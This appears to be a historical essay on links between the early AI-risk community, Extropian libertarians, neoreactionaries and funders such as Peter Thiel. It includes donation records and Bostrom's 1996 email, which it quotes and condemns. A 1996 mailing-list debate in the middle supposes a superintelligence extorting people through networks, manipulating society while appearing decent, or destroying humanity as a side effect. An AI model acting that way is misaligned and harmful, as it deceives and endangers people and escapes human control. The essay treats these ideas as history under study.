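# Ties between the early AI-risk community, libertarians, neoreactionaries and tech funders, 2000s and 2010s

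## The groups, the people and what counts as a tie

From about 2000 a small number of people, many in or near San Francisco, began to organise around the worry that an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human could end in catastrophe for humanity. They did much of their thinking in public, on email lists and blogs. Technology libertarians, who hold that individual liberty and voluntary exchange should replace most of what governments do, also took part. Some of them argued with the people worried about AI, and a few paid for their work. Later the neoreactionaries, a much smaller set of writers who reject democracy and equality as political ideals, appeared on the same blogs. Critics have since treated all of these people as one milieu, and have asked whether the research field now called AI safety got its outlook, or at least its bad reputation in some quarters, from those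 associations.

### Three circles

The AI-risk community, meaning the people and organisations who worked on this danger from about 2000, began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. In 2000, when he was twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, gives the date as 27 July. The "singularity" is the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By its own account, its founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem, which researchers now call alignment. MIRI now argues that the world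 should stop all AI development until someone has solved that problem.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was Yudkowsky's counterpart in academia. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

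Much of the community's activity took place on blogs that did not appear to be about AI. In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on errors in human reasoning. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had lost patience with the reasoning of the people on SL4, his mailing list about the far future, and left to do AI research alone. In this account, he made less progress than he wanted and decided that he first had to teach the habits of thought the research needed. In early 2009 he used his posts to start a community site, LessWrong. (LessWrong's history gives the date as February, while the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives early March. According to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, Yudkowsky tested the site with posting closed to ordinary members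 and opened it to them on 5 March, which probably explains the difference.) The institute recruited there, as it told its supporters in its review of 2009.

Around 2013, many of the site's best-known writers left for their own blogs. One was Slate Star Codex, by a psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander and has continued it as Astral Codex Ten since 2021. The readers and writers around these blogs are the rationalist community. It overlaps heavily with the AI-risk community, though many of its members joined for other reasons.

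The technology libertarians had no founding date or headquarters. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the institute money and joined its board of advisors in February 2006. Patri Friedman, a software engineer, co-founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 to promote self-governing settlements at sea. Both took part in an April 2009 discussion at Cato Unbound, the online journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *The Dark Enlightenment*, the philosopher Nick Land called the discussion a milestone because libertarian thinkers there voiced their disillusionment with democratic politics "with unusual forthrightness".

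Hanson is a less clear case. Cato Unbound's contributor page, *Robin Hanson*, lists him as an associate professor at George Mason University and a research associate at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The Oxford position ties him to the AI-risk community, and he also wrote for Cato Unbound, a libertarian site. Writing for the site is poor evidence of his politics, which have to be established from his own statements.

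Land belongs to the third circle. Its other main figure, the programmer Curtis Yarvin, was active earlier, starting the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. The historian Joshua Tait, quoted in Commonweal, calls Yarvin the "founding theorist" of neoreaction. Land taught at the University of Warwick until 1998, moved to Shanghai, and gave the movement its second name with his 2012 essay. The journalist Park MacDougald's *The Darkness Before the Right* describes the movement as a loose grouping more than a single ideology, including religious traditionalists, white nationalists and "techno-commercialists" who do not always get along. It was never large, and Alexander, an opponent, later estimated it at "a few hundred very online people" in Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*

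On AI, Land and Yudkowsky want opposite things. According to MacDougald, Land ridicules the idea that people could make a vastly superior intelligence serve their goals. MIRI also thinks this is very hard. But Land considers any attempt to stop such an AI futile, and he sides with the capitalist competition he expects to produce it.

### Dates, 2000 to 2019

Most of the dates for the institute and its donors come from Timelines.

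| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
| February 2005 | The institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Thiel matches other people's donations to the institute and becomes an adviser |
| May 2006 | The first Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, takes place at Stanford |
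| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias begins |
| 2007 | Yarvin starts Unqualified Reservations |
| November to December 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate how suddenly AI might overtake humanity |
| February to March 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| April 2009 | Thiel and Friedman take part in the Cato Unbound discussion |
| 2012 | Land publishes *The Dark Enlightenment*; the institute holds its last Summit |
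| 2013 | The institute becomes MIRI; Alexander starts Slate Star Codex and posts a long rebuttal of neoreaction |
| 2015 | Thiel's period as an important funder of MIRI ends |
| 2016 | Donald Trump wins the US presidency, and the alt-right becomes widely known; Yarvin declares his blog finished |
| 2017 | A new team relaunches LessWrong |
| January 2019 | Yarvin leaves Tlon, the software company he co-founded |

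If MIRI's account of its own history is right, Yudkowsky had turned from speeding AI up to making it safe by 2003, two years before Thiel's matching offer and four years before Yarvin's first post, so neither man can have given the institute its original concern about AI safety. The timing does not rule out influence from the libertarians Yudkowsky associated with earlier on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group.

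### Neoreaction, libertarianism and the alt-right

Neoreaction came out of libertarianism and kept some of its aims. In his first post, Yarvin wrote that he would love to live in a libertarian society but doubted there was a path to one. *Reading Moldbug* (2015), a blogger's summary of another Yarvin post, "Why I Am Not A Libertarian", explains his reasoning. He sees liberty as a desirable outcome, like peace, but argues that limits on government, the usual libertarian remedy, do not hold. A government that promises to restrict itself can drop the promise at any time, and he thinks it probably will once that becomes profitable.

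Yarvin proposed keeping political power undivided and owned by shareholders, who would appoint a ruler much as they appoint a company's chief executive. Residents could leave but would have no vote. In a 2010 essay, "From Mises to Carlyle: My Sick Journey to the Dark Side of the ...", he described his move from the ideas of Mises, a free-market economist, to those of Carlyle, a Victorian admirer of strong rulers. The essay opens *Moldbug on Carlyle*, a later collection.

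Libertarians and neoreactionaries look most alike, and are easiest to confuse, when they argue for the right to leave, or "exit". A libertarian who wants to found a town at sea may be happy for it to hold elections, while Yarvin and Land propose exit as a replacement for elections.

The alt-right differs from neoreaction. Matthew Lyons (2017), in *Ctrl-Alt-Delete*, defined it as a loosely organised far-right movement that works mainly through internet activism, brings together several branches of white nationalism, and had a "symbiotic relationship" with Trump's presidential campaign. Alexander's retrospective contrasts the two by class and style, describing neoreactionaries as elitists who wrote earnest ten-thousand-word essays and wanted competent rulers to take charge of a gullible public, and the alt-right as populist, ironic and based on Twitter. The magazine The Point similarly contrasted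 the alt-right's irony with neoreaction's worked-out programme. Yarvin's early posts support this distinction, judging by the long extracts in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*. In them he described fascism as reaction with "cancerous tumors of democracy", and wanted his readers to stay out of elections, protests and campaigns for that reason.

The distinction is not sharp, though. MacDougald counted white nationalism as one of the three strands of neoreaction, and he thought even the other neoreactionaries leaned towards a belief in heredity that "bleeds easily into outright racism". Some of them took up the alt-right label once it became fashionable. Alexander also argues that Yarvin dropped his own warnings in the late 2010s to lend Trump's movement intellectual glamour.

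The date of a tie therefore matters. In 2008 Yarvin was an obscure blogger who feared populism. Anyone who replied to him then could not have known that Republican politicians would later cite him, but could already read his case against democracy.

The AI-risk community had different kinds of ties to libertarians and to neoreactionaries. The libertarian ties were early, open and practical, and included donations and a seat on an advisory board. The neoreactionary ties are thinner and people dispute what they mean, since they consist mostly of blog comments and replies. People probably conflate the two mainly because Thiel funded both the institute and, through his venture fund, Yarvin's company.

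### Six kinds of tie

"Tie" can mean almost anything, so it helps to sort the evidence into kinds. These run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

1. A shared idea. Two people hold the same thought, which either may have reached alone or found in a third place. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* (2017) begins with a text for a 2004 conference in which Thiel wrote that the attacks of 11 September 2001 marked the failure of the Enlightenment's heritage, and the essay treats such claims as neoreaction's principal attitude. The likeness is real. But Yarvin did not start blogging until 2007, so Thiel cannot have got the thought from his blog.

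2. A shared venue. Both people write on the same site, belong to the same list or speak at the same event. They could then have known each other's work. How much more it means depends on the door: anybody can leave a comment on an open blog, whereas a conference speaker usually needs an invitation.

3. A debate. One person answers the other at length, which shows attention and usually disagreement. Hanson and Yudkowsky were close enough to run a blog together and still spent the last weeks of 2008 arguing about AI.

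4. A shared funder. The same person or fund pays both. This shows that the funder saw something worth paying for in each, and by itself says nothing about what the recipients think of one another.

5. Shared staff. One person works for both groups, or moves from one to the other. That can bring daily contact and some say over what an organisation does. It matters a good deal whether the person held the views in question at the time, and whether the employer knew.

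6. Endorsement. Someone accepts the other's view or cause in their own words. Nothing else on this list shows agreement without further evidence, and even an endorsement has a direction. Timelines calls Thiel an "enthusiastic endorser" of the institute, which does not make the institute an endorser of Thiel's politics.

The ties are ranked by what they show about agreement. Ranking them by influence could produce quite a different order, since a large grant from a donor whose politics all the staff dislike may change an organization more than warm praise from a stranger.

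People readily mistake debate for endorsement. Alexander wrote a 30,000-word rebuttal of neoreaction. By his account, the movement's supporters decided that anyone who engaged with them at such length must like them, and they commented on his blog for years. He says the movement's enemies drew the same conclusion and harassed him.

Longer chains are worse. Suppose an astronomer runs a small charity that looks for dangerous asteroids. A rich enthusiast for private spaceflight gives it money. He also owns shares in a software firm whose founder blogs in favour of abolishing parliaments. Years ago the founder left some comments on the charity's public forum, and one of the regulars wrote a long reply criticising his politics in detail. A newspaper could report that the charity shares a backer with an enemy of democracy, whose ideas its supporters have discussed at length. This would be true,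 but many readers would conclude that the astronomer wants to abolish parliaments, or at least doesn't mind the idea.

Each link on its own is weak evidence of agreement. The rich man paid for telescopes in one case and software in the other. The founder needed nobody's permission to comment. The newspaper implicitly counts the long reply as evidence of agreement, when it is evidence against it. Agreement also doesn't pass along a chain of links. If one in three of the people this donor gives to share his politics, one in three of the founders he invests in do too, and the two are independent, then the recipient and the founder will both share his politics in one case out of nine. Even then, the politics they share with him may have nothing to do with parliaments.

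This defence would be weaker if the astronomer had also hired the founder's co-author and asked the founder to speak every spring. Together, those ties would be real evidence of whom the charity associated with. Several weak ties can show closeness, but it takes many more of them to show agreement.

The first question is how close these circles were, including which people had ties, of what kind and in which years. Archives, tax filings, staff pages and surveys can answer much of this. The second question is whether the ties changed anything. Records help less here, because they don't show whether the institute would have chosen different research, or looked to governments sooner, if other people had funded it. A tie may affect a group's reputation even if its members never agreed with the people they were tied to, because critics can still hold it against them. But it affects the group's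 priorities only if some decision would otherwise have gone another way.

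## The Extropian mailing list and its libertarian politics

The oldest ties between the AI-risk community and libertarians formed on an email list. Its members, the Extropians, were transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Most were also libertarians. Max More, a philosopher who had studied at Oxford, started the movement in 1988 with a magazine, *Extropy*, named for the opposite of entropy. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that the first issue had a print run of fifty copies. The email list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994.

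Several people who later mattered to the AI-risk community met on the list. Bostrom posted as a student in London and Hanson from Caltech. In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, used the list to advertise his website, whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. Wei Dai and Hal Finney, whose work on digital money preceded Bitcoin, also posted. Hanson later published *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a selection from a September 1998 debate, in which Finney discussed the claim that people could understand posthumans no better than insects understand people.

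The surviving archive lacks the list's earliest messages. In June 1999 another member, Harvey Newstrom, told Yudkowsky that the list had once admitted only paying members and that nobody had archived its early days. Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. The public archive begins in the summer of 1996 and holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors, written over roughly eight years. It records who wrote what, but it is a much poorer guide to what the list as a whole believed, because it contains nothing from people who read without posting.

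### Spontaneous order

The movement's written creed, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), listed five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The principle of spontaneous order contained most of the creed's politics.

A spontaneous order is an arrangement that arises without a designer as many individuals pursue their own ends. The economist Friedrich Hayek used the idea to explain markets. In his example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce. Hayek thought no planner could gather the scattered knowledge needed to achieve the same result. Max More accepted this argument in full. Prices, he wrote, carry more information than any person or organisation could collect, and Extropians rejected "central control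 by self-proclaimed experts".

He then extended the idea well beyond economics, citing biological evolution, ecosystems, the brain, artificial life and computer systems that allocate processing power through something like a market as examples of spontaneous order. A theory about prices thus became part of a programme about technology. If markets and the evolution of intelligence are the same kind of process, a government that holds back a technology is obstructing evolution, which is worse than misallocating resources. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but also promised that Extropians would not "stifle evolutionary advancement".

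Max More listed democracy with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as something people were "evolving away from". In its place he expected power to be spread among autonomous agents whose plans the market would coordinate, nearly the reverse of the single ruler Yarvin later proposed. More's recommended reading included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a case for a society without government. Friedman is the father of the seasteader Patri Friedman. The list also included books on nanotechnology and robots, and came with a note that inclusion did not imply full agreement. In the Ottawa Citizen (1995), More suggested private ownership of the air as an answer to pollution.

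A weakness of the argument is that many unplanned things, such as parasites and arms races, are bad, and an unregulated race to build AI would also be a spontaneous order. Max More saw at least the general problem. In August 1996 he told the list that he had been thinking for over a year about dropping the principle of spontaneous order, partly because few people understood it and partly because it might imply that Extropians liked every spontaneous order and its results.

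More's first replacement, "Self-Ownership", was hardly less libertarian, and his outline of it that September still included free markets. He made a larger change two years later. On 11 October 1998 he wrote that he still thought markets were usually the best way to organise things, but no longer wanted to make them an essential part of the principles. He said a system that allocated goods without money would be compatible with the principles if someone could make it work, but a "Stalinist transhumanism" would not. Ten days later he announced a revision in which "Open Society" replaced spontaneous order.

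The new section in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998) supports free speech, the rule of law and decentralised power, and drops the line about evolving away from democracy. It does not commit Extropians to any particular economic structure. It keeps a right of exit, allowing people to join strict or hierarchical communities as long as they are free to leave.

More's changes to the text did not necessarily change the members' politics. Two years later, Goertzel still described the vast majority of Extropians as radical libertarians who wanted to abolish government or come close to it. An undated *Extropianism FAQ* also mentions the "libertarian orientation of most extropians". Neither source is a count, but the 1998 principles alone would give a reader the wrong idea of the list's politics.

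### An argument about AI in 1996

In August and September 1996, members argued about both AI danger and social order in a thread titled "Thinking about the future". Anders Sandberg, a Swedish student who later worked at Bostrom's institute, suggested that humanity's successors would probably not out-compete people, because they would occupy a somewhat different niche. Max More was less sure, because a superintelligence might arrive before good robots did and run on the computer networks that people depended on, where it could extort them on a huge scale. He concluded that researchers should pay attention to the values they built into such machines.

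On 26 August, Hanson (1996) replied that More attributed too much to values and too little to institutions. The United States is not usually at war with Mexico, he wrote, and this has little to do with how much Americans care about Mexican lives. He pointed instead to armies that deter nations, laws that deter criminals, and people's need for one another. He saw little to fear from AIs that owned property and had a place in human institutions, except that they might do people's jobs better for less money. The next day Sandberg agreed with More that values mattered, but thought they might be hard to code and liked the idea of raising an AI like a child. Hanson maintained that deterrence works across a wide range of values, so nobody has to get the values exactly right.

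Bostrom asked whether this meant that a malicious AI would leave people alone because harming them was illegal. Hanson answered that it more or less did, and that in the worst case "we would hunt it down and kill it", and perhaps its kin as well.

Others thought a superintelligence might harm people without having a motive to. Dan Clemmensen expected the important superintelligence to be one that wanted to become more intelligent, since it would keep improving itself. Clemmensen wrote that it might gather the mass of the solar system to build more computing capacity and destroy humanity as a "trivial side effect".

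On 3 September Bostrom argued that a malicious, full-blown superintelligence could probably annihilate humanity within decades if it were the only one in the world. It would not need its own weapons, because it could manipulate a society through suggestions that seemed reasonable while appearing perfectly decent. Hanson accepted this for a single AI far ahead of everything else, but thought the case unrealistic because any one AI would probably have rivals close behind it, "so they can police each other".

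Bostrom replied the following day that an AI clever enough to improve its own design would become cleverer still and so improve itself faster, and the contest might end before anyone else knew it had started. If progress was slower, he added, the later AIs would in effect be the offspring of the first and might inherit its values, in which case they would be little use in policing it.

Eric Watt Forste drew most directly on libertarian economics. He argued that a superintelligence would want things done in the world, and that the knowledge it needed would be scattered among billions of human brains, where only the market could reach it efficiently. It would therefore do better to trade with people than to ignore them. He thought anyone seriously worried should look for flaws in Hayek's arguments before building the machine. The obvious objection is Clemmensen's view that the AI would need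 people only until it had built its own tools, which he thought might take days or weeks.

In this thread, the argument from Hayek served to calm fears about AI, and the fears came from people reasoning about intelligence and self-improvement. One thread is too small a sample to represent eight years of messages, but it is some evidence against the idea that worry about AI grew out of the list's libertarianism. Hanson and Bostrom had also come to the question of whether one AI could pull far ahead of the rest, which Hanson and Yudkowsky would debate in the last weeks of 2008.

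### Yudkowsky's lists and the Sysop

Yudkowsky was a libertarian at this time. His email signature in June 1999 included the words "Voting for Libertarians". Goertzel reported that Yudkowsky traced his libertarianism partly to his childhood, when loving and well-meaning people had harmed him because they did not understand him, and that he thought governments failed their citizens in the same way.

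In *The Singularitarian Principles*, revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote of his own movement that "Singularitarian grew out of transhumanist anarchocapitalism, which grew out of libertarian science fiction". Singularitarians were working to create greater-than-human intelligence, and one of their principles was not to suppress technologies. Yudkowsky opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology even though he believed it would lead to a short war across the whole planet.

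He granted that an intellectual heritage is not an argument and gave four reasons against suppressing technology. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that transhumanists who each tried to suppress the technology they feared would only sabotage one another. He also argued that fear of technology spreads, so a law on nanotechnology would prepare the way for a law on AI, and that nobody could trust their own judgment enough to steer the future this way. His concern about a law on AI is striking now that MIRI wants a worldwide halt to AI development. But even then he was not an orthodox libertarian. He thought the selfishness in some transhumanist ethics was part of an overreaction to communism, and he refused to call anyone a Singularitarian who wanted a Singularity only for themselves.

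His plan for what should follow the Singularity upset libertarians on the list. In the "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator of a computer network, a friendly superintelligence would be present in all the matter people used. It would let them do as they liked but block any attempt to violate another person's rights, much as a computer rejects a forbidden command. Gordon Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, objected that the Sysop would limit what he could do even with computing matter built by his own nanobots. He would rather risk destruction than give up his freedom for safety.

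Yudkowsky's standing reply was to challenge people to name one concrete thing that a person ought to be able to do and that the Sysop would prevent. Jim Fehlinger took up the challenge, arguing that the Sysop would have to out-think all its clients for ever and might go wrong at some point. He asked whether the clients could then vote unanimously to get rid of it, or whether one of them could leave for good. Another member, Justin Corwin, asked why he could not simply run away. Yudkowsky replied that Corwin would have to build his starship from matter in the solar system, and that the Sysop would be in that matter too.

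The scenario kept the libertarian rule that nobody may coerce anybody else, but not the usual libertarian safeguards of divided power and the ability to leave. Yudkowsky's co-founder Brian Atkins wrote in August 2001 that he would not call it a libertarian society "or any other society", since people could form whatever governments they liked inside it. By then the institute's founders were defending a future that some anarchists on the list could not accept.

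Yudkowsky had meanwhile started mailing lists of his own. In April 1999 he announced one for Singularitarians and named the Extropians list as its "original parent". He said members had complained that the parent list had too little practical discussion and nobody with the resources to act. The new list excluded discussion of ethics, philosophy and whether a given future was desirable. He thought it needed money more than brains, so he expected to relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" who was interested. Goertzel says that discussions on this list led to the founding of the Singularity Institute.

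SL4, a mailing list running by March 2000, was named for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. Its rules on politics differed from the Extropians'. In April 2002, Yudkowsky advised the Extropians to moderate their list and described the practice of another list, almost certainly SL4, which he made a show of not naming. When a political argument started there, the moderator reminded members that "this is not the Extropians list" and called politics, seen from inside, "a sport with teams". They could have a favourite team but should not cheer for it on the list.

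The separation was only partial, since SL4 held online chats on the Extropy Institute's server. It is hard to tell from SL4's archive whether its members were any less libertarian, because a rule against political talk discouraged them from voicing agreement as well as disagreement.

### Objections to the libertarian line

Goertzel had tried to start an argument about this in the mid-1990s. He suggested on the Extropians list that compassion is an ethical universal and that not all human dealings are, or should be, economic. Members responded with "a bit of flaming" and some rebuttals in the style of Ayn Rand, then returned to their earlier discussion.

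In his 2000 essay, Goertzel objected to the alliance of transhuman technology with an "uncompassionate libertarian philosophy". He shared the Extropians' impatience with governments that restrict experiments on one's own body, and thought the Extropians were more interesting than most writers. He thought libertarians could plausibly claim that a society without government would be best for the poor, but they gave this so little attention that he wondered whether they meant it. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who told an interviewer in 1993 that the social effects of robots hardly mattered because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He also described a friend, Sasha Chislenko, who once said, only half joking, that people who could not pay for air should suffocate, but who was unfailingly generous in real life.

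Goertzel's essay is thin evidence about the Extropians in general. He admits that Moravec was playing devil's advocate and warns against generalising from Chislenko, and More's ideal Extropian was supposed to be benevolent. The essay is better evidence that a transhumanist could reject Extropian politics early and in public. Goertzel also judged the Extropians very unlikely to gain the power to impose their ideas.

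Transhumanists already had an organisation without the libertarian creed, the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded in 1998. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes it as a home for transhumanists across the political spectrum and an attempt to build a more academically respectable movement. Calling this a split may overstate the division, because Max More helped draft the association's founding declaration and removed markets from his own Extropian principles the same year.

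James Hughes, an American sociologist who became the association's executive director, made the fullest case for what he called democratic transhumanism in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He agreed with libertarians that people should control their own bodies and minds. But he wanted governments to ensure that enhancement technologies were safe and available to everyone, because an unregulated market guarantees neither. In his view, transhumanists therefore needed the state, which many Extropians hoped to abolish.

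The quarrel continued after the new principles were introduced. In a 2007 exchange on the blog Amor Mundi, *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy*, a correspondent summarised the blogger's complaint that libertarian dogmatism pervaded transhumanism because of the Extropians' historical role. The correspondent agreed that libertarian ideologues were "frustrating and prevalent", and that transhumanists underestimated how much large corporations, universities and governments would do to develop the technologies they wanted.

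### Bostrom's message of August 1996

A message Bostrom sent to the list on 24 August 1996 became international news in 2023. In a thread about offensive ways of speaking, he wrote that he liked an "uncompromisingly objective" style, and that a repugnant formulation appealed to him more so long as it was logically correct. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites," a sentence he said he liked and thought was true. He explained that he meant black people probably had a lower average IQ than mankind in general, though he said he might be wrong about the facts. He denied disliking black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. He wrote that most people would take the sentence for a declaration of hatred, which he spelled out with a racial slur. He thought that he and "many other persons on this list" would appreciate such bluntness, but that it might work badly on outsiders.

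The archive is not enough to confirm what many other people appreciated, but it does contain objections. Sarah Marr replied that "stupid" is a highly emotive word, so the sentence was not objective, and she worried about the damage to Extropianism. She did not address the claim about IQ. (Her reply is dated earlier than the message it answers, presumably because a computer's clock was wrong.) Forste told Bostrom that a writer who insists on easily misunderstood wording will run into trouble, but had no problem with stating such claims without emotionally loaded language.

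On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published the message himself, along with *Apology for an Old Email*. He had heard that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material and wanted to disclose the message first. Sandberg linked to the apology on Twitter two days later. The Daily Beast, Vice and the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported the story.

Bostrom completely repudiated the email, calling it disgusting and the slur repulsive. He said it did not accurately represent his views, "then or now", and that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He called unequal access to education, nutrients and health care deeply unfair, and said it leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes in cognitive capacity. He left to others the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, which he said was outside his expertise. He said he did not support eugenics as people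 commonly understand the term, but favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement.

The words "then or now" are hard to reconcile with a message in which he wrote that he thought the sentence was true, unless he meant only its tone. In another message, on 26 August 1996, he was still defending provocative words as "the most expressive part of my language", and a few days later he suggested that a critic had misread "Blacks are" as "All blacks are". These passages show that he had not yet given up the sentence, but neither defends the slur, so both are compatible with a prompt apology for using it.

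Many readers thought Bostrom's apology made things worse. One commenter on the EA Forum post *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* found it terribly written and more concerned with damage control than with the people he had hurt. The commenter thought he sounded as if he might still hold the views to some degree, and that the passage on genes sounded like a dog whistle. Others asked why the apology discussed eugenics. Vice connected the email to criticism of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, and noted that critics had already called Bostrom's concern about "dysgenic pressures" eugenicist.

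The message is evidence about Bostrom in 1996, not about the list's other members. It contains nothing about libertarianism or AI.

The chair of Oxford's philosophy faculty board wrote to students that she was "appalled and upset" by the email, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom*. The university's investigation ended in August 2023. In the extract that Bostrom added to his apology, the investigators told him they did not consider him a racist or think he held racist views, and that they believed the apology was sincere.

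## Financial records: who paid for what

American charities must file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. These returns, together with the Singularity Institute's announcements and donor lists, show roughly how much Thiel gave the institute and when, with gaps for several years. Private foundations file a fuller version that lists every grant recipient, so his foundation's returns also show what else he was funding. They don't include his venture fund's stake in Yarvin's company because it was an investment, not a grant.

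### Small in total, large at the time

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list last updated on 30 April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the effective altruism movement, has given $15,925,143, or 9.8 times as much. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, has personally given $1,631,447, or $4,447 more than the Thiel Foundation.

These totals are less exact than they look. MIRI's list of recent donors, which includes Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, counts "matching funds leveraged" in their totals, apparently meaning money that someone else gave because of their gifts. Thiel is on a separate list of past donors that has no such note, so MIRI may have calculated his total differently. MIRI also does not say whether the foundation's total includes money Thiel gave in his own name. Given these uncertainties, a gap of $4,447 is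 too small to be meaningful, but a ratio of nearly ten to one is large enough to rely on.

The list also omits donors who did not want to be named, some of them very large. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes the biggest donors without giving amounts, including three anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The named donors are in order of size. One of the anonymous investors is listed above Open Philanthropy, so has probably given more than $15.9 million. Thiel's foundation is listed sixth.

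ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects the institute's tax returns, lists its contributions for every year from 2010 to 2024, and they total about $61.6 million. Thiel's donations, including some made before 2010, equal less than 3 per cent of that sum. But $25.8 million of it arrived in 2021 alone, six years after his period as an important funder had ended, whereas the institute received $756,002 in contributions in 2010. A donor who looks minor on the lifetime list may once have been essential, since a cheque for $250,000 would have been a third of the donations in 2010 but 1 per cent of them in 2021.

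### Thiel's gifts year by year

Thiel's support began with the matching offer in the winter of 2005 to 2006, when he promised to add a dollar for every dollar that other people gave, up to a limit. Reports of his generosity sometimes mistake this limit for the amount he gave.

In 2007, for example, the institute announced a $400,000 matching drive, and Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on a blog about longevity, described it as funded by Thiel. Yet the announcement quoted in the post thanked "our matching fund donors", in the plural. Thiel's recorded gift for the year was $125,000. That figure comes from *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009 by someone who was deciding whether to donate. Two other people gave $75,000 and $123,000 in 2007, so Thiel supplied 39 per cent of the $323,000 in large gifts. His share of the institute's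 whole income must have been somewhat lower, because it also had smaller donors and had begun to earn money from its conference. (The person who gave $123,000 is missing from MIRI's current list of named donors.)

The same analysis includes a 2006 donation from Thiel, which the analyst learned of from the institute, not its returns. Public support rose sharply that year and stayed high, which the analyst attributed to new large donors. The analyst, who had expected "a broad donor base of small donations", found that Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of the institute's revenue. The institute reported the theft of $118,803 in 2009, equal to 19 per cent of its gross receipts for the year. Its savings would not have covered a year of spending, and it could not easily have replaced a major donor.

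The clearest statement of Thiel's share comes from early 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff. According to the published notes (Karnofsky 2011), they said they had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would make his share 36 to 50 per cent. But both sides agreed to treat the financial figures as rough estimates, and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, wrote afterwards that 2010 had been a better year than 2009, when gross receipts were $631,794. The 2010 tax return supports this, showing revenue of $914,898. If Thiel gave the $250,000 in that calendar year, he provided about 33 per cent of donations and 27 per cent of all revenue.

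That was still a lot of money for such a small organisation. Thiel's gift would have paid the salaries of all four full-time employees, who earned about $226,000 between them, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky. But the institute ended 2010 with a surplus of $270,229, so without the gift it would roughly have broken even on the same spending. Its reserves would have been much smaller, and it would probably have hired more cautiously.

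Thiel also tried to get other rich people to give. At an event in December 2010, he offered to match attendees' donations to eight unusual nonprofits, up to $1,000 per person for each group. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimated that 200 people were there, so the offer could have cost Thiel $1.6 million. On that estimate, the institute could have received at most $200,000 in matching money, and it presumably received less.

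The Thiel Foundation's *Form 990-PF* (2015) lists a grant of $250,000 to MIRI for 2014. This was 20 per cent of the contributions MIRI received that year and 22 per cent of its revenue, which was lower than its contributions because of a loss on the sale of assets. By then MIRI had net assets of $2.2 million, more than two years' spending, so losing Thiel's support would have hurt much less than in 2010.

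| Year | Thiel's gift | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $125,000 | $323,000 in large individual gifts | 39% |
| 2010 | about $250,000 | $756,002 in contributions | about 33% |
| 2014 | $250,000 | $1,237,556 in contributions | 20% |

These three gifts come to $625,000, leaving about $1 million of MIRI's total for the other years. Even if Thiel had given the full $1,627,000 between 2010 and 2015, it would have been only a quarter of the contributions in those six years. He was probably the institute's most important donor for some of its early life, but the figures do not show him providing most of its funding in any year.

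The institute also used Thiel's endorsement to bolster its credibility. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky complained that many impressive people were loosely connected with the institute, such as by speaking at its conference, but few explicitly endorsed it. The staff replied that some did, and that "the biggest two are probably" Thiel and Tallinn. This did not especially persuade Karnofsky, who already knew about Thiel and was more interested in talking to Tallinn. He told the staff that he accepted many of their premises but was far from convinced that they had the right team or approach. He later ran Open Philanthropy, which became MIRI's largest named donor.

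### What else Thiel paid for

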